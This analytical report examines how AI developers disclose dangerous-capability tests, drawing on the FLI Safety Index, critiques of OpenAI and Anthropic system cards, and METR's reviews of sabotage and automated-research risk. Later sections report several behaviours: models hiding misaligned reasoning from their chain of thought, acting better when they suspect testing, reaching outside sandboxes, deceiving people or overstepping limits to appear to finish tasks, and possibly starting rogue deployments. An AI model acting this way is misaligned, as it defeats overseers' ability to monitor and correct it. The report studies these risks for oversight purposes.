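### How much weight the grades can bear

A Risk Assessment grade combines a company's testing, its openness and its willingness to pay people who find flaws, so a company that ran excellent tests but described them badly could get the same grade as one that described mediocre tests well. The three leading companies all received a C+, but the reviewers put Google DeepMind slightly behind the other two on the detail in its model cards, and that comment is better evidence about reporting than the grades are.

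Some reviewers also objected to the scope of the tests. One called the companies' definition of dangerous capabilities "overly narrow", and another complained in 2025 that no company assessed risks to the climate or environment. Describing the existing tests more fully would not address these objections.

The reviewers' weights and individual grades are private. One reviewer might treat the lack of uplift trials as decisive while another ignored it, and the average would hide their disagreement. The Future of Life Institute defends letting reviewers choose their own weights as a way of using their expert judgement, but concedes that this conflicts with consistency. By contrast, readers of the Foundation Model Transparency Index can look up the mark for each question and dispute it.

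The Future of Life Institute is not neutral, since it campaigns for stronger controls on AI and says in the summary of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that it wants the grades to create "reputational pressure". One indicator in the Information Sharing domain is whether a company has endorsed a statement, promoted by the institute, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. These indicators can affect the overall grade but not the Risk Assessment grade, which is therefore safer to use here.

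The institute limits its influence over the grades by having outside experts award them and by publishing the evidence it gave those experts. But its staff choose the indicators and prepare the sheets, so a reviewer who relies on the sheets will miss anything they leave out. Five of the seven reviewers also lead or founded organisations that work on AI safety or governance. That doesn't necessarily make their grades wrong, but a different panel might well have been more lenient.

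The report also gives OpenAI two overall grades for the same score of 2.28, a C in the tables and a C+ in the text. The C is almost certainly correct, because the 2025 edition gave each average the highest letter grade whose value it reached, and a C+ starts at 2.3. That edition gave Google a C for its 2.28 in information sharing. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reported a C for OpenAI. OpenAI's overall score was 2.31 seven months earlier, so its apparent drop from C+ to C was a change of 0.03 points.

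Among other mistakes, the institute's list of company achievements credits Meta with a bug bounty that covers catastrophic risks, but according to the grading sheet, the bounty for Meta AI is restricted to privacy and security flaws. These errors do not discredit the index, but they are a reason to rely on the sheets more than the summary, and to check the companies' own documents where a detail matters.

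Mistral, which came last overall, told AFP that the framework did not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral publishes its models' weights, and some indicators fit closed models better, but the objection is much less convincing for dangerous capability tests. A company cannot recall published weights, so users of an open model have at least as much reason as users of a closed one to want test results before release.

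### Do the results support the conclusions?

A company can describe its tests in detail and still draw a conclusion that the results do not justify. Luca Righetti, who co-wrote STREAM, examined such a case in *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (2024). ("CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) OpenAI had concluded that its o1-preview model could help experts plan a biological attack but could not give novices meaningful help in making a weapon, arguing that the work required hands-on laboratory skills that the model could not replace. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a finding that the model could meaningfully help novices would have required stronger safeguards before release.

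Righetti compared this conclusion with three of OpenAI's published test results:

1. On ProtocolQA, which asks what went wrong in a laboratory procedure, o1-preview did at least as well as human experts. OpenAI had not made this comparison clear in its system card.
2. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, the model also scored well. OpenAI gave no human score, so for all a reader knew, the model matched the experts.
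3. On Cloning Scenarios, a test about planning genetic experiments, the model scored below the experts. But the experts could use software that the model lacked, and a novice working with both the model and the software might have done better than the model alone.

The first result is evidence against OpenAI's conclusion, the second is consistent with either view, and the third supports the conclusion only weakly. None of them shows that o1-preview could have helped a novice make a weapon, because a model can answer written questions as well as an expert while the person using it still fails at the laboratory work. OpenAI may therefore have been right, but it would have needed to explain why strong scores on tests of laboratory troubleshooting did not undermine its claim about laboratory skills.

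OpenAI's later reports include some of the missing comparisons. For GPT-5.5, the Future of Life Institute records results from 19 people with doctorates on an open-ended version of ProtocolQA, and from 12 on another troubleshooting test. OpenAI also treated GPT-5.5 as having "High" biological capability, so it no longer relied on the claim Righetti had questioned.

Dillon Bowen and colleagues argued in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) that companies should publish results for a model both before and after adding safeguards, because either result can mislead by itself. For example, a company might report only that its finished model scored 15% on a weapons test. If the model also scored 15% without safeguards, it probably lacks the ability being tested. But if it scored 70% without them, public safety depends on the safeguards, and anyone who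 steals the weights or gets around the refusals could get far more dangerous help.

Bowen and colleagues found that leading companies rarely tested both versions, used methods that were hard to compare, and often described results too vaguely for policymakers to use. They proposed requiring companies to disclose both sets of results to approved government bodies. As with STREAM's attestations, outsiders would have to trust the body that saw the results.

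Meta's conclusion about Muse Spark has roughly the form the reviewers wanted. Meta judged that the model without safeguards met its "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and that safeguards reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower". Readers can therefore see that the case for release depends on the safeguards, and can concentrate on the evidence for them. Google gave outside testers access to Gemini 3.1 Pro without its safety filters, but Google's sheet does not mention a version that had not been trained to refuse requests. If the model still refused some requests, its scores may understate what it could do.

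Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, made similar criticisms of several companies on two websites. He assessed the companies' efforts to prevent catastrophic risks on AI Lab Watch, and examined the safety claims they based on test results on AISafetyClaims. He argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic often reported strong scores without explaining why those scores were consistent with safety. He also thought weak elicitation led the companies to underestimate what their models could do.

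One of his examples was OpenAI's o3, which matched or beat human experts on several biology tests. OpenAI did not say what results would have put the model above the "High" threshold, an omission that Reed and colleagues also found. Stein-Perlman last updated both websites in September 2025, so they cover none of the 2026 reports.

The reasons the Future of Life Institute collected in its grading sheets allow a similar check on some of those. Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether Opus 4.7 could help people make known biological or chemical weapons, and it applied protections anyway. That decision needs little support from test results because Anthropic assumed the worse case, but its claim that the model could not help create *novel* weapons needs more.

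As evidence for that claim, Anthropic reported that expert testers found the model weak at tasks that required new approaches. It also reported that the model did worse than Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model, on two tasks involving biological sequences. The experts' finding is directly relevant to the claim, but the comparison is useful only if readers know how far Mythos Preview was from the threshold.

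Anthropic's conclusion about automated AI research is harder still to check. Anthropic decided that Opus 4.7 was below the threshold partly because the model did not seem close to replacing its research staff. The company's responsible scaling officer, who oversees its safety framework, made this qualitative judgement based on conversations with employees and observation of their work. Anthropic also ran task-based tests but did not use them for the decision. The judgement may well be better informed than any benchmark, but an outsider cannot do what Righetti did and compare it with published scores.

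## How reports changed between 2024 and 2026

Nobody appears to have graded a 2024 report and a 2026 report from the same company against the same checklist. The available evidence of how the contents changed comes from the companies' own summaries, passages that commentators quote, and the Future of Life Institute's records. It goes back to 2024 for OpenAI and to 2025 for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The evidence shows more gains than losses, with the clearest gain at Meta, but some of the details that disappeared were useful.

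### ProtocolQA in three OpenAI reports

OpenAI repeatedly reports results on ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can identify what went wrong in a laboratory procedure, and what readers can learn from those results has changed each time.

In the 2024 system card for o1-preview, OpenAI did not make clear that the model did at least as well as human experts. A reader of the card alone would learn only that the model could solve some share of the problems.

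OpenAI switched to an open-ended version for o3 in April 2025, so the results can't be compared with the multiple-choice scores. A model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest from four options would score about 63% on the multiple-choice version, but 50% on the open-ended one. A reader who missed the change might think a new model had got worse when it had improved.

By the time of GPT-5.5, in April 2026, OpenAI was reporting the scores of 19 people with doctorates on the open-ended version. Readers can now roughly compare the model with trained people on the same questions. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% confidence interval for the average of only 19 people would extend about 7 points in either direction.

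Less depended on the comparison by then, though, because OpenAI already treated GPT-5.5 as having "High" biological capability, and a score below the experts' would not have changed its safeguards. It is still unclear how far the model is from the next level, and a test of everyday troubleshooting provides little evidence about that.

### Anthropic's biology sections

In spring 2025, Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark in its Opus 4 card. That autumn, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), it also gave "pass@5" results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some long-form tasks. These results show how often at least one of five attempts succeeded.

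In 2026, Anthropic reported its conclusions using two levels, CB-1 and CB-2, defined in the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could substitute for the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

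That is a clear statement of the threat, and the admission of uncertainty is useful. But it does not show whether anyone at the company disagreed, which reports should disclose under STREAM. The same sentence could have come from a safety team whose members were all 70% sure or from one that split seven to three.

#### The Mythos 5.2 exercise

The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, contains an exercise in which teams of people used the model on two scientific scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results at length in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*:

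- Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5.
- 13 of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, and 14 of 16 in the rare-earth scenario, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.
- No team's report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

From the graders' estimate, a reader can calculate that the model made the work about seven times faster if a team used the full 16 hours, or two working days. The number of participants also shows how imprecise the answers are, since 13 out of 16 has a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 93%. Anthropic also disclosed that the teams had significant trouble with its products and tools, which suggests that the results understate what the model could do with fewer such problems. It is a good sign that the company disclosed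 this, because it weakens the company's own conclusion.

The exercise still does not replace an uplift trial, which would have measured the model's effect by including a control group that worked without it. The 15 days are the graders' guess, and the participants had just used the model when they guessed how they would have done without it.

Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but objects that the company does not explain what higher number would have changed its conclusion. He calls the latest results a modest improvement, yet the graders' estimate rose by almost 80% in about seven weeks. Whether that is modest depends on where the threshold lies. If he has read the card correctly, the lack of a stated threshold is a step back from Opus 4, when Anthropic at least published one for each benchmark. Those earlier thresholds may have been easier to set, since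 choosing a pass mark for a quiz is simpler than deciding when a model can replace a rare expert.

#### Comparisons with the previous model

Anthropic often supports its conclusions by comparing a new model with a recent one. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 said the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5. In September, the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 said the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 on chemical and biological tests, and had not improved on several weaknesses that had disqualified Mythos 5.1 from CB-2.

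Naming a model's weaknesses is more informative than comparing totals, because readers can check whether the next model still has them. In the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic reported that the model cited literature of only shallow relevance and overestimated how new its minor variations were. But a reader who wants the full case for Opus 5.5 also needs the Mythos 5.1 card. This is also the setting where McCaslin and colleagues expected "ratcheting".

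Developers can also change the threshold. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous risk report. Anthropic at least announced the change under its own heading, but readers comparing reports from before and after it still have to check whether "below the threshold" means the same thing in both.

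#### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic now releases the same model in two forms, which makes it harder to say which safeguards were active. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable as the version for everyone, with strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos as the version for approved organisations. When Fable blocks a biology request, Opus 5 answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A reader therefore also needs the biology results for Opus 5 to know what a blocked user might still learn.

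Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, with equally robust safeguards. The share of requests blocked could have fallen from 10% to 6%, or from 1% to 0.6%, and the 40% figure alone doesn't show how many of the blocks were mistakes. A technical report from GovAI, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, recommends that companies publish the rate of false alarms on harmless prompts and assess the safeguards separately for each version they offer. It acknowledges that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work, so for now each company chooses its own measure.

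#### Corrections

Anthropic's 2026 system cards include dated lists of corrections. Two days after publishing the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic added a one-line note that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had contributed to its Virology Capabilities Test evaluation. The note gives readers a reason to ask how independent that evaluation was. In the April *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group, to match that group's latest report.

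Dated corrections let readers see what a company originally wrote and when it changed the text. In 2025, Google deleted the promise of regular reports in its Gemini 2.5 Pro card without a dated correction, so readers could find the change only by comparing two versions.

### Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI

Meta's reporting became more detailed. Its model card for Llama 4 mentioned expert-designed tests and red-teaming for chemical, biological and similar weapons but gave no details or numerical results, according to the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 comparison. A year later, Meta's safety report on Muse Spark included specific elicitation methods and separate conclusions for the model with and without safeguards.

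In 2025, Google DeepMind covered the same weapons in three pages of its Gemini 2.5 Pro card (pages 9 to 11). It reported results on three public benchmarks: a set of virology questions from SecureBio, LAB-Bench, and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. It also had experts make open-ended assessments of biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Since then, the company has moved this material into separate safety reports, which allow more room.

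Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro relies on the Gemini 3 Pro report for details of its methods, so readers have to assume that the methods stayed the same.

There is less evidence on xAI. Its *Grok 4 Fast model card* (2025), from September, reuses a standard test of whether the model refuses to help with serious crimes. xAI had introduced that test in its Grok 4 card, so it already had some kind of settled format.

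In the Grok 4 Fast card, xAI concluded that the model posed a low risk of malicious use, saying that its safeguards removed "a majority of the risk" from abuse. Readers can't judge that claim without knowing how large the risk was to begin with, and a refusal test does not measure what the model could do if it complied. By April 2026, xAI's card for Grok 4.20 also covered the model's capabilities in weapons-related science.

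### Gains and losses

The table shows how particular details changed. The labels in the last column are judgements about individual passages, not validated scores, and another reader could reasonably label some passages differently. The table leaves out items that can't be compared well across the years, such as example questions and confidence intervals.

| Company | Detail | Earlier | Later | Change |
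| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Human comparison on ProtocolQA | o1-preview, 2024: unclear | GPT-5.5, 2026: 19 people with doctorates | Gain |
| OpenAI | Randomised trial with people | GPT-5, 2025: mentioned | GPT-5.5, 2026: not mentioned | Loss |
| Anthropic | Biology results that would raise the risk level | Opus 4, 2025: one threshold per benchmark | Mythos 5.2, 2026: none stated, according to Mowshowitz | Apparent loss |
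| Anthropic | Threshold for AI research | Opus 4.7, April 2026: qualitative judgement | Opus 5.5, September 2026: a doubling of the pace of development | Gain |
| Google DeepMind | Testing methods | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025: brief, in the model's own card | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026: partly in an earlier model's report | Mixed |
| Meta | Weapons tests | Llama 4, 2025: no details or numbers | Muse Spark, 2026: methods, and conclusions with and without safeguards | Gain |

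### Cyber tests have more numbers

Developers report larger tests for cyberattacks than for biology, partly because software can check whether an attack worked. The Future of Life Institute's record of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card, from autumn 2025, cites pages 32 to 45 on the subject. Anthropic described the model's working environment, which included a terminal, a code editor and standard hacking tools. It used 23 private challenges made with the security company Irregular, and simulated networks of 25 to 50 computers built with Carnegie Mellon University.

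With only 23 challenges, a score near 50% would have a margin of error of about 20 points in either direction. By November 2026, Anthropic was also using a test with 1,829 known software vulnerabilities. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3%. With that many items, the margin of error on the difference is only about 2 points, so the 8.3-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

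Even a precise result can look large or small depending on how it is described. Help Net Security reports the gap as a relative increase of 10.2%, but the share of vulnerabilities the model missed fell from 18.7% to 10.4%, a drop of 44%. The second figure may be more useful to a defender who wants to know how many vulnerabilities remain. A reader who has both original scores can calculate either figure.

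Other scores have no clear maximum. Mowshowitz reports that Mythos 5.2 solved 341 of 869 tasks (39%) in ExploitGym, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, and says that some of the tasks are impossible. If a third of them were, the model would have solved 59% of the rest. Tests also change names. The test that Anthropic's September card calls OSS-Fuzz had become the Binary Exploitation Benchmark by November, so someone tracking results by name would think a new test had replaced it.

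The larger problem is that these tests don't match the conclusion Anthropic draws from them. Its higher threshold for cyberattacks concerns models that can run whole operations by themselves, adapt to stay inside a network, and develop new methods of attack. A test made of published vulnerabilities cannot measure whether a model can develop new methods. The model may also have read about some of the vulnerabilities in training, so readers need to know when each one became public.

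Anthropic wrote in its September card that it saw "no indication" that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities. This is reassuring only if any of the tests could have produced such an indication. Evidence from real software may be more relevant. Help Net Security quotes a Mozilla engineer as saying that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1 in searches for flaws in Firefox. Finding a new flaw differs from inventing a new method of attack, but a report should explain how the company distinguishes the two. Mowshowitz asks what result would have changed Anthropic's mind in the cyber section, as he does for biology, and admits that he does not know how to find the right answer.

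Anthropic also reported on whether models break out of a sandbox, the closed environment in which it tests them. In more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weak sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside it 3.1% of the time, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. The company disclosed that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 more often suspected they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did. Part of the fall might therefore be due to Mythos 5.2 behaving better when it suspects a test.

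### AI research has a number and a dispute about it

Reporting on AI research, the risk that a model greatly speeds up the development of its successors, has moved in a different direction, towards figures that outsiders can discuss. In April 2026, Anthropic relied on a senior employee's qualitative judgement that Opus 4.7 was below the threshold. In the Opus 5.5 card in September, it reported that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling of the pace of development that it could attribute to AI.

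Mowshowitz disputed the equivalent claim for Mythos 5.2. He cited the evaluator METR's estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of 1.88 (95% confidence interval 1.62 to 2.28). METR refitted its statistical model 100 times, and 32 of the fits gave a factor of 2 or more. Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic therefore could not be confident that the factor was below 2.

His argument works against a confident claim but less well against a claim about what is most likely. The central estimate is under 2 and is for a later internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5.2. He could not have made this argument against April's qualitative judgement.

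The dispute also revealed a difference between two Anthropic documents. Anthropic's threshold applies if the company either observes or expects such a speed-up. In the Mythos 5.2 card, the company wrote that it did not believe internal use of the model had doubled the pace. A day after the release, according to Mowshowitz, it updated its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public. It disclosed in the update that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. The two statements are compatible, but someone who read only the system card would have missed the more important one.

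Much of the other evidence on AI research is still vague. METR's summary in the card repeats Anthropic's statement that the model solves "a clear majority" of an internal set of research tasks, each representing about a month of unpublished academic work. The statement omits the exact percentage and the number of tasks, both of which are included in the equivalent cyber results.

One improvement is that Anthropic has publicly replaced an earlier interpretation of its progress with a more worrying one. The company tracks general capability with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It had described its recent progress as a one-time jump, but in the Mythos 5.2 card it reported that a lasting increase in the rate of progress now fits the data better.

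### Longer reports

System cards have grown longer. The weapons section of the Opus 4 card ended on page 103, according to the Future of Life Institute, so the card had at least that many pages. The Sonnet 4.5 card had at least 148 pages, and the Fable 5.1 card had more than 200, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong.

Campsie and colleagues made the most systematic study of length, collecting about 476,000 words from 22 model and system cards in September 2026. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, or roughly two hours of reading each. The average across all 22 documents was only about 21,600 words, so the higher figure presumably excludes the shorter model cards. Anthropic's cards were the longest on average. OpenAI's longest, for GPT-6 Astra, has 28,000 words according to Free Systems' online collection, slightly fewer than the average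 system card.

Campsie and colleagues then tried to condense each model's documents into a trading-card-sized summary, with a few headline scores and a short description, to see whether readers could compare models that way. They give several reasons why this is hard. Some companies report dozens of numerical tests and others only a handful. Two companies may name the same benchmark but run it with different subsets of tasks, different tools or different amounts of reasoning. Scores on the older benchmarks cluster near the maximum, and replacing those benchmarks with harder ones makes it difficult to compare scores over time.

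This supports the view that more pages have not made the reports easier to compare. However, the online collection can't be used to measure change since 2024, because 24 of its 28 models date from 2026. The other four are all from OpenAI, and the oldest is o3, from April 2025. The trading cards also emphasise general ability. The one for GPT-6 Astra leads with scores for unfamiliar games and advanced mathematics, which are weak evidence of whether the model could help someone cause severe harm.

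The reports are longer partly because they cover new subjects, such as model welfare, and partly because they repeat material from earlier ones. Mowshowitz found no meaningful differences between the training summary in the Mythos 5.2 card and earlier versions. To avoid repeating its argument about misalignment (the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend), Anthropic states only what has changed since its last risk report. In November, for instance, it noted that the model had become better at acting covertly, but not by enough to overturn the argument.

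Mowshowitz likes this format, which saves regular readers a lot of time, but he worries that it encourages the company to dismiss each small change and rely on an old argument for too long. New readers have to go to the August risk report for the full argument, and its section on misalignment is about 60 pages long.

The length of a report is a poor guide to how much readers learn from it. If Anthropic had stated in one sentence what feasibility score would count as reaching CB-2, readers could have judged the reported 3 out of 10 for themselves. Several of the most useful additions since 2024 are nearly as short, such as giving the number of people in a human comparison or including a test's version in its name.

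### No sign of explicit adoption

Web searches found no statement by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI that it follows STREAM or has used its template. This is weak evidence that no such statement exists, because a web search could easily miss a footnote in a long system card.

GovAI, which employs two of STREAM's authors, does not claim that anyone uses the standard. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it writes only that its researchers "proposed" STREAM, and it uses the same verb on STREAM's web page. GovAI would have had good reason to mention a company's commitment, since it describes advising companies on their safety frameworks as a focus of its year. But the report covers less than five months after STREAM came out, which gave companies little time to change their templates and publish new cards. GovAI's plans for 2026 include research on audits and on compliance with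 new laws, but no second version of STREAM.

Outside evaluators have gone further. SecureBio has adopted AEF-1, a standard for independent and transparent assessments from the AI Evaluator Forum, and says it applies the standard's principles to every model assessment it conducts. It also publishes some of its findings separately from the developer, as it did for GPT-5.5. However, SecureBio helped write AEF-1, and an organisation can more easily follow its own rules than a list that came mostly from other people, which is what companies must accept if they adopt STREAM.

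Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to an external standard. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the code requires them to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that match what a likely attacker could do. This requirement covers how companies run tests, so a company could meet it fully and still publish a score without stating the number of attempts.

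## Reviews by outsiders with access to unpublished material

Someone who grades a published report against a checklist can identify missing details but cannot verify the ones provided. A reviewer who sees the company's internal evidence can check whether the published account matches it and whether anything left out would change the conclusion. Such reviews are scarce, as the expert panel behind the AI Safety Index complained. The best-documented reviews come from METR, a non-profit evaluator that employs two people who co-wrote STREAM.

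Between October 2025 and May 2026, METR published three reviews of Anthropic's arguments about risk: *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), and *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). "Sabotage" here means a model acting on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

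| Review published | Subject | Time since METR got access | Unpublished material METR saw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 28 October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 10 weeks | Full text, draft internal review, sample test data, evidence on autonomy, answers to a checklist |
| 12 March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 weeks | Five redacted passages, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions |
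| 8 May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models | 9 weeks | Survey questions, internal review, some results of monitoring for faster research |

### A wrong answer about training

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk from Anthropic's deployed models was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report alongside METR's review and an internal one.

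METR began by sending Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that had to hold for outsiders to trust the results. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide a dangerous ability. Others concerned the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Anthropic monitors this reasoning for signs of trouble, but if training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out and still act on them.

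Anthropic first answered that it had put a negligible amount of this pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic's own staff had missed the mistake, and readers could not have caught it from the published text.

METR agreed that the risk of sabotage was low, but thought that Opus 4 might hide simple misaligned reasoning by not writing it down, and that it might behave better in tests because it recognised them as tests. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Anthropic dealt with more issues than this drop suggests, because some of those in the final version were new.

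The redactions in the public report were small and mostly covered how Anthropic trains its models and how one generation differs from the next. METR judged them fair and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one in the text. It also persuaded Anthropic to describe in general terms some redacted evidence about how much more computing went into Opus 4 than into its predecessor, but METR could not verify those estimates itself. To look for contradictions, METR had planned to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, but it interviewed only one before publishing.

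### Sixteen employees and one missing answer

Anthropic published its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, and METR started work the next day. METR again agreed with the conclusion but had two major objections. Anthropic's tests of the model's aims relied on artificial scenarios that the model might recognise, and the report contained very little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do.

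Some of what Anthropic said privately contradicted its published results. One test measured whether the model could finish a suspicious side task unnoticed, and the system card described one score on it as an approximate upper bound. Anthropic told METR that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

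Anthropic revised the report after seeing METR's draft, and METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. One dropped objection was that Anthropic looked for dangerous aims arising mainly from reinforcement learning (training by reward), although earlier stages of training could also produce them. METR (2026) expected the public version to change in the same way, but recommended that people read its review of the original because Anthropic had sent that version out first. METR accepted all five redactions, though it thought Anthropic could have published part of one redacted passage with little downside.

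The weakest evidence was a staff survey, which was Anthropic's main reason for thinking that Opus 4.6 could not automate the company's research. According to the sabotage report, none of the 16 participants believed that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given some improvements to the software around it. The system card disclosed that three of them had first called this likely and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic then asked those five what they had meant.

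In March, METR understood that all five had changed their answers, and worried only that the follow-up might have pressured them. By May, it had learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted that person as a "no" because the respondent "was clearly answering something different". METR had also seen the wording of the survey. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the published result would have been the same whether all 16 employees put the chance at 40% or thought it impossible.

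METR (2026) agreed in May that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but it would probably have disagreed if it had had to rely only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It relied partly on its own tests, and partly on people having used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of the model automating a scientific field. The evidence from those months of use did not exist when Anthropic released the model. METR's agreement therefore supports Anthropic's conclusion much more than the reasoning behind it.

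METR also published a second version of the May review, which assumed that Anthropic would disclose the missing answer and describe the software improvements as "modest", as the survey had. METR had no marked redactions to assess, although Anthropic's argument relied heavily on internal results that the company had only summarised.

These reviews also help to explain why Reed and colleagues found no adequate account of the results that would have changed a company's conclusion. Someone who read only the published reports could not tell whether a company had set such conditions and kept them private. METR read Anthropic's unredacted texts on sabotage and made much the same complaint. In October it asked Anthropic to say which evidence was critical to its argument, and in March it wrote that Anthropic never specified how much misbehaviour would count as a sign of dangerous aims. The most likely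 explanation is that Anthropic had not written these conditions down, at least for sabotage.

### Four companies in the same month

A review of one document covers only what that document covers. METR's May review, for example, did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model whose system card Anthropic had already published in April. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published that same month, avoids this problem by assessing companies over a period instead of one model at its release.

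Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought. They also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast it was improving. METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it very hard to detect or shut down.

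METR drew on tests, public documents and incidents that the companies had reported to it privately. Agents could finish some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but they did worse at stealth and strategic judgement. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

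A model report published at release could not support a conclusion like this, because it covers only one model and the developer may already be using a stronger one internally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that the breadth of the exercise and the depth of access allowed METR to state a limit on the risk without the caveats that its earlier projects had needed.

The companies still had considerable control. They could not veto the public report, but any of them could have withdrawn partway through without the public being told, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company joined and left. Companies could also redact or anonymise their own information, and METR mentioned this only where it thought the redaction was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR left out some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried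 not to invite comparisons between the companies, so readers can learn little from the report about which of them is most open.

### More access and heavier redaction

METR's most in-depth review of a company came in autumn 2026, when Anthropic supplied internal data over about 11 weeks and let METR interview staff, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI had caused most of the increase.

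The access mattered to this finding. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data included three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump.

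On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report. METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Earlier reviews had mostly disputed the quality of the evidence, but this time METR questioned whether Anthropic had correctly judged its models against the threshold.

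Readers cannot follow METR's reasoning very far because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose the redactions, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety framework, wrote that the company had "redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic withheld the details because they were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a roadmap for going faster.

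The second reason is serious because a faster race would increase the risk METR was studying. But Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and the redactions protected its business. An outsider cannot tell how much each motive contributed to the redactions.

### How outside findings reach the model report

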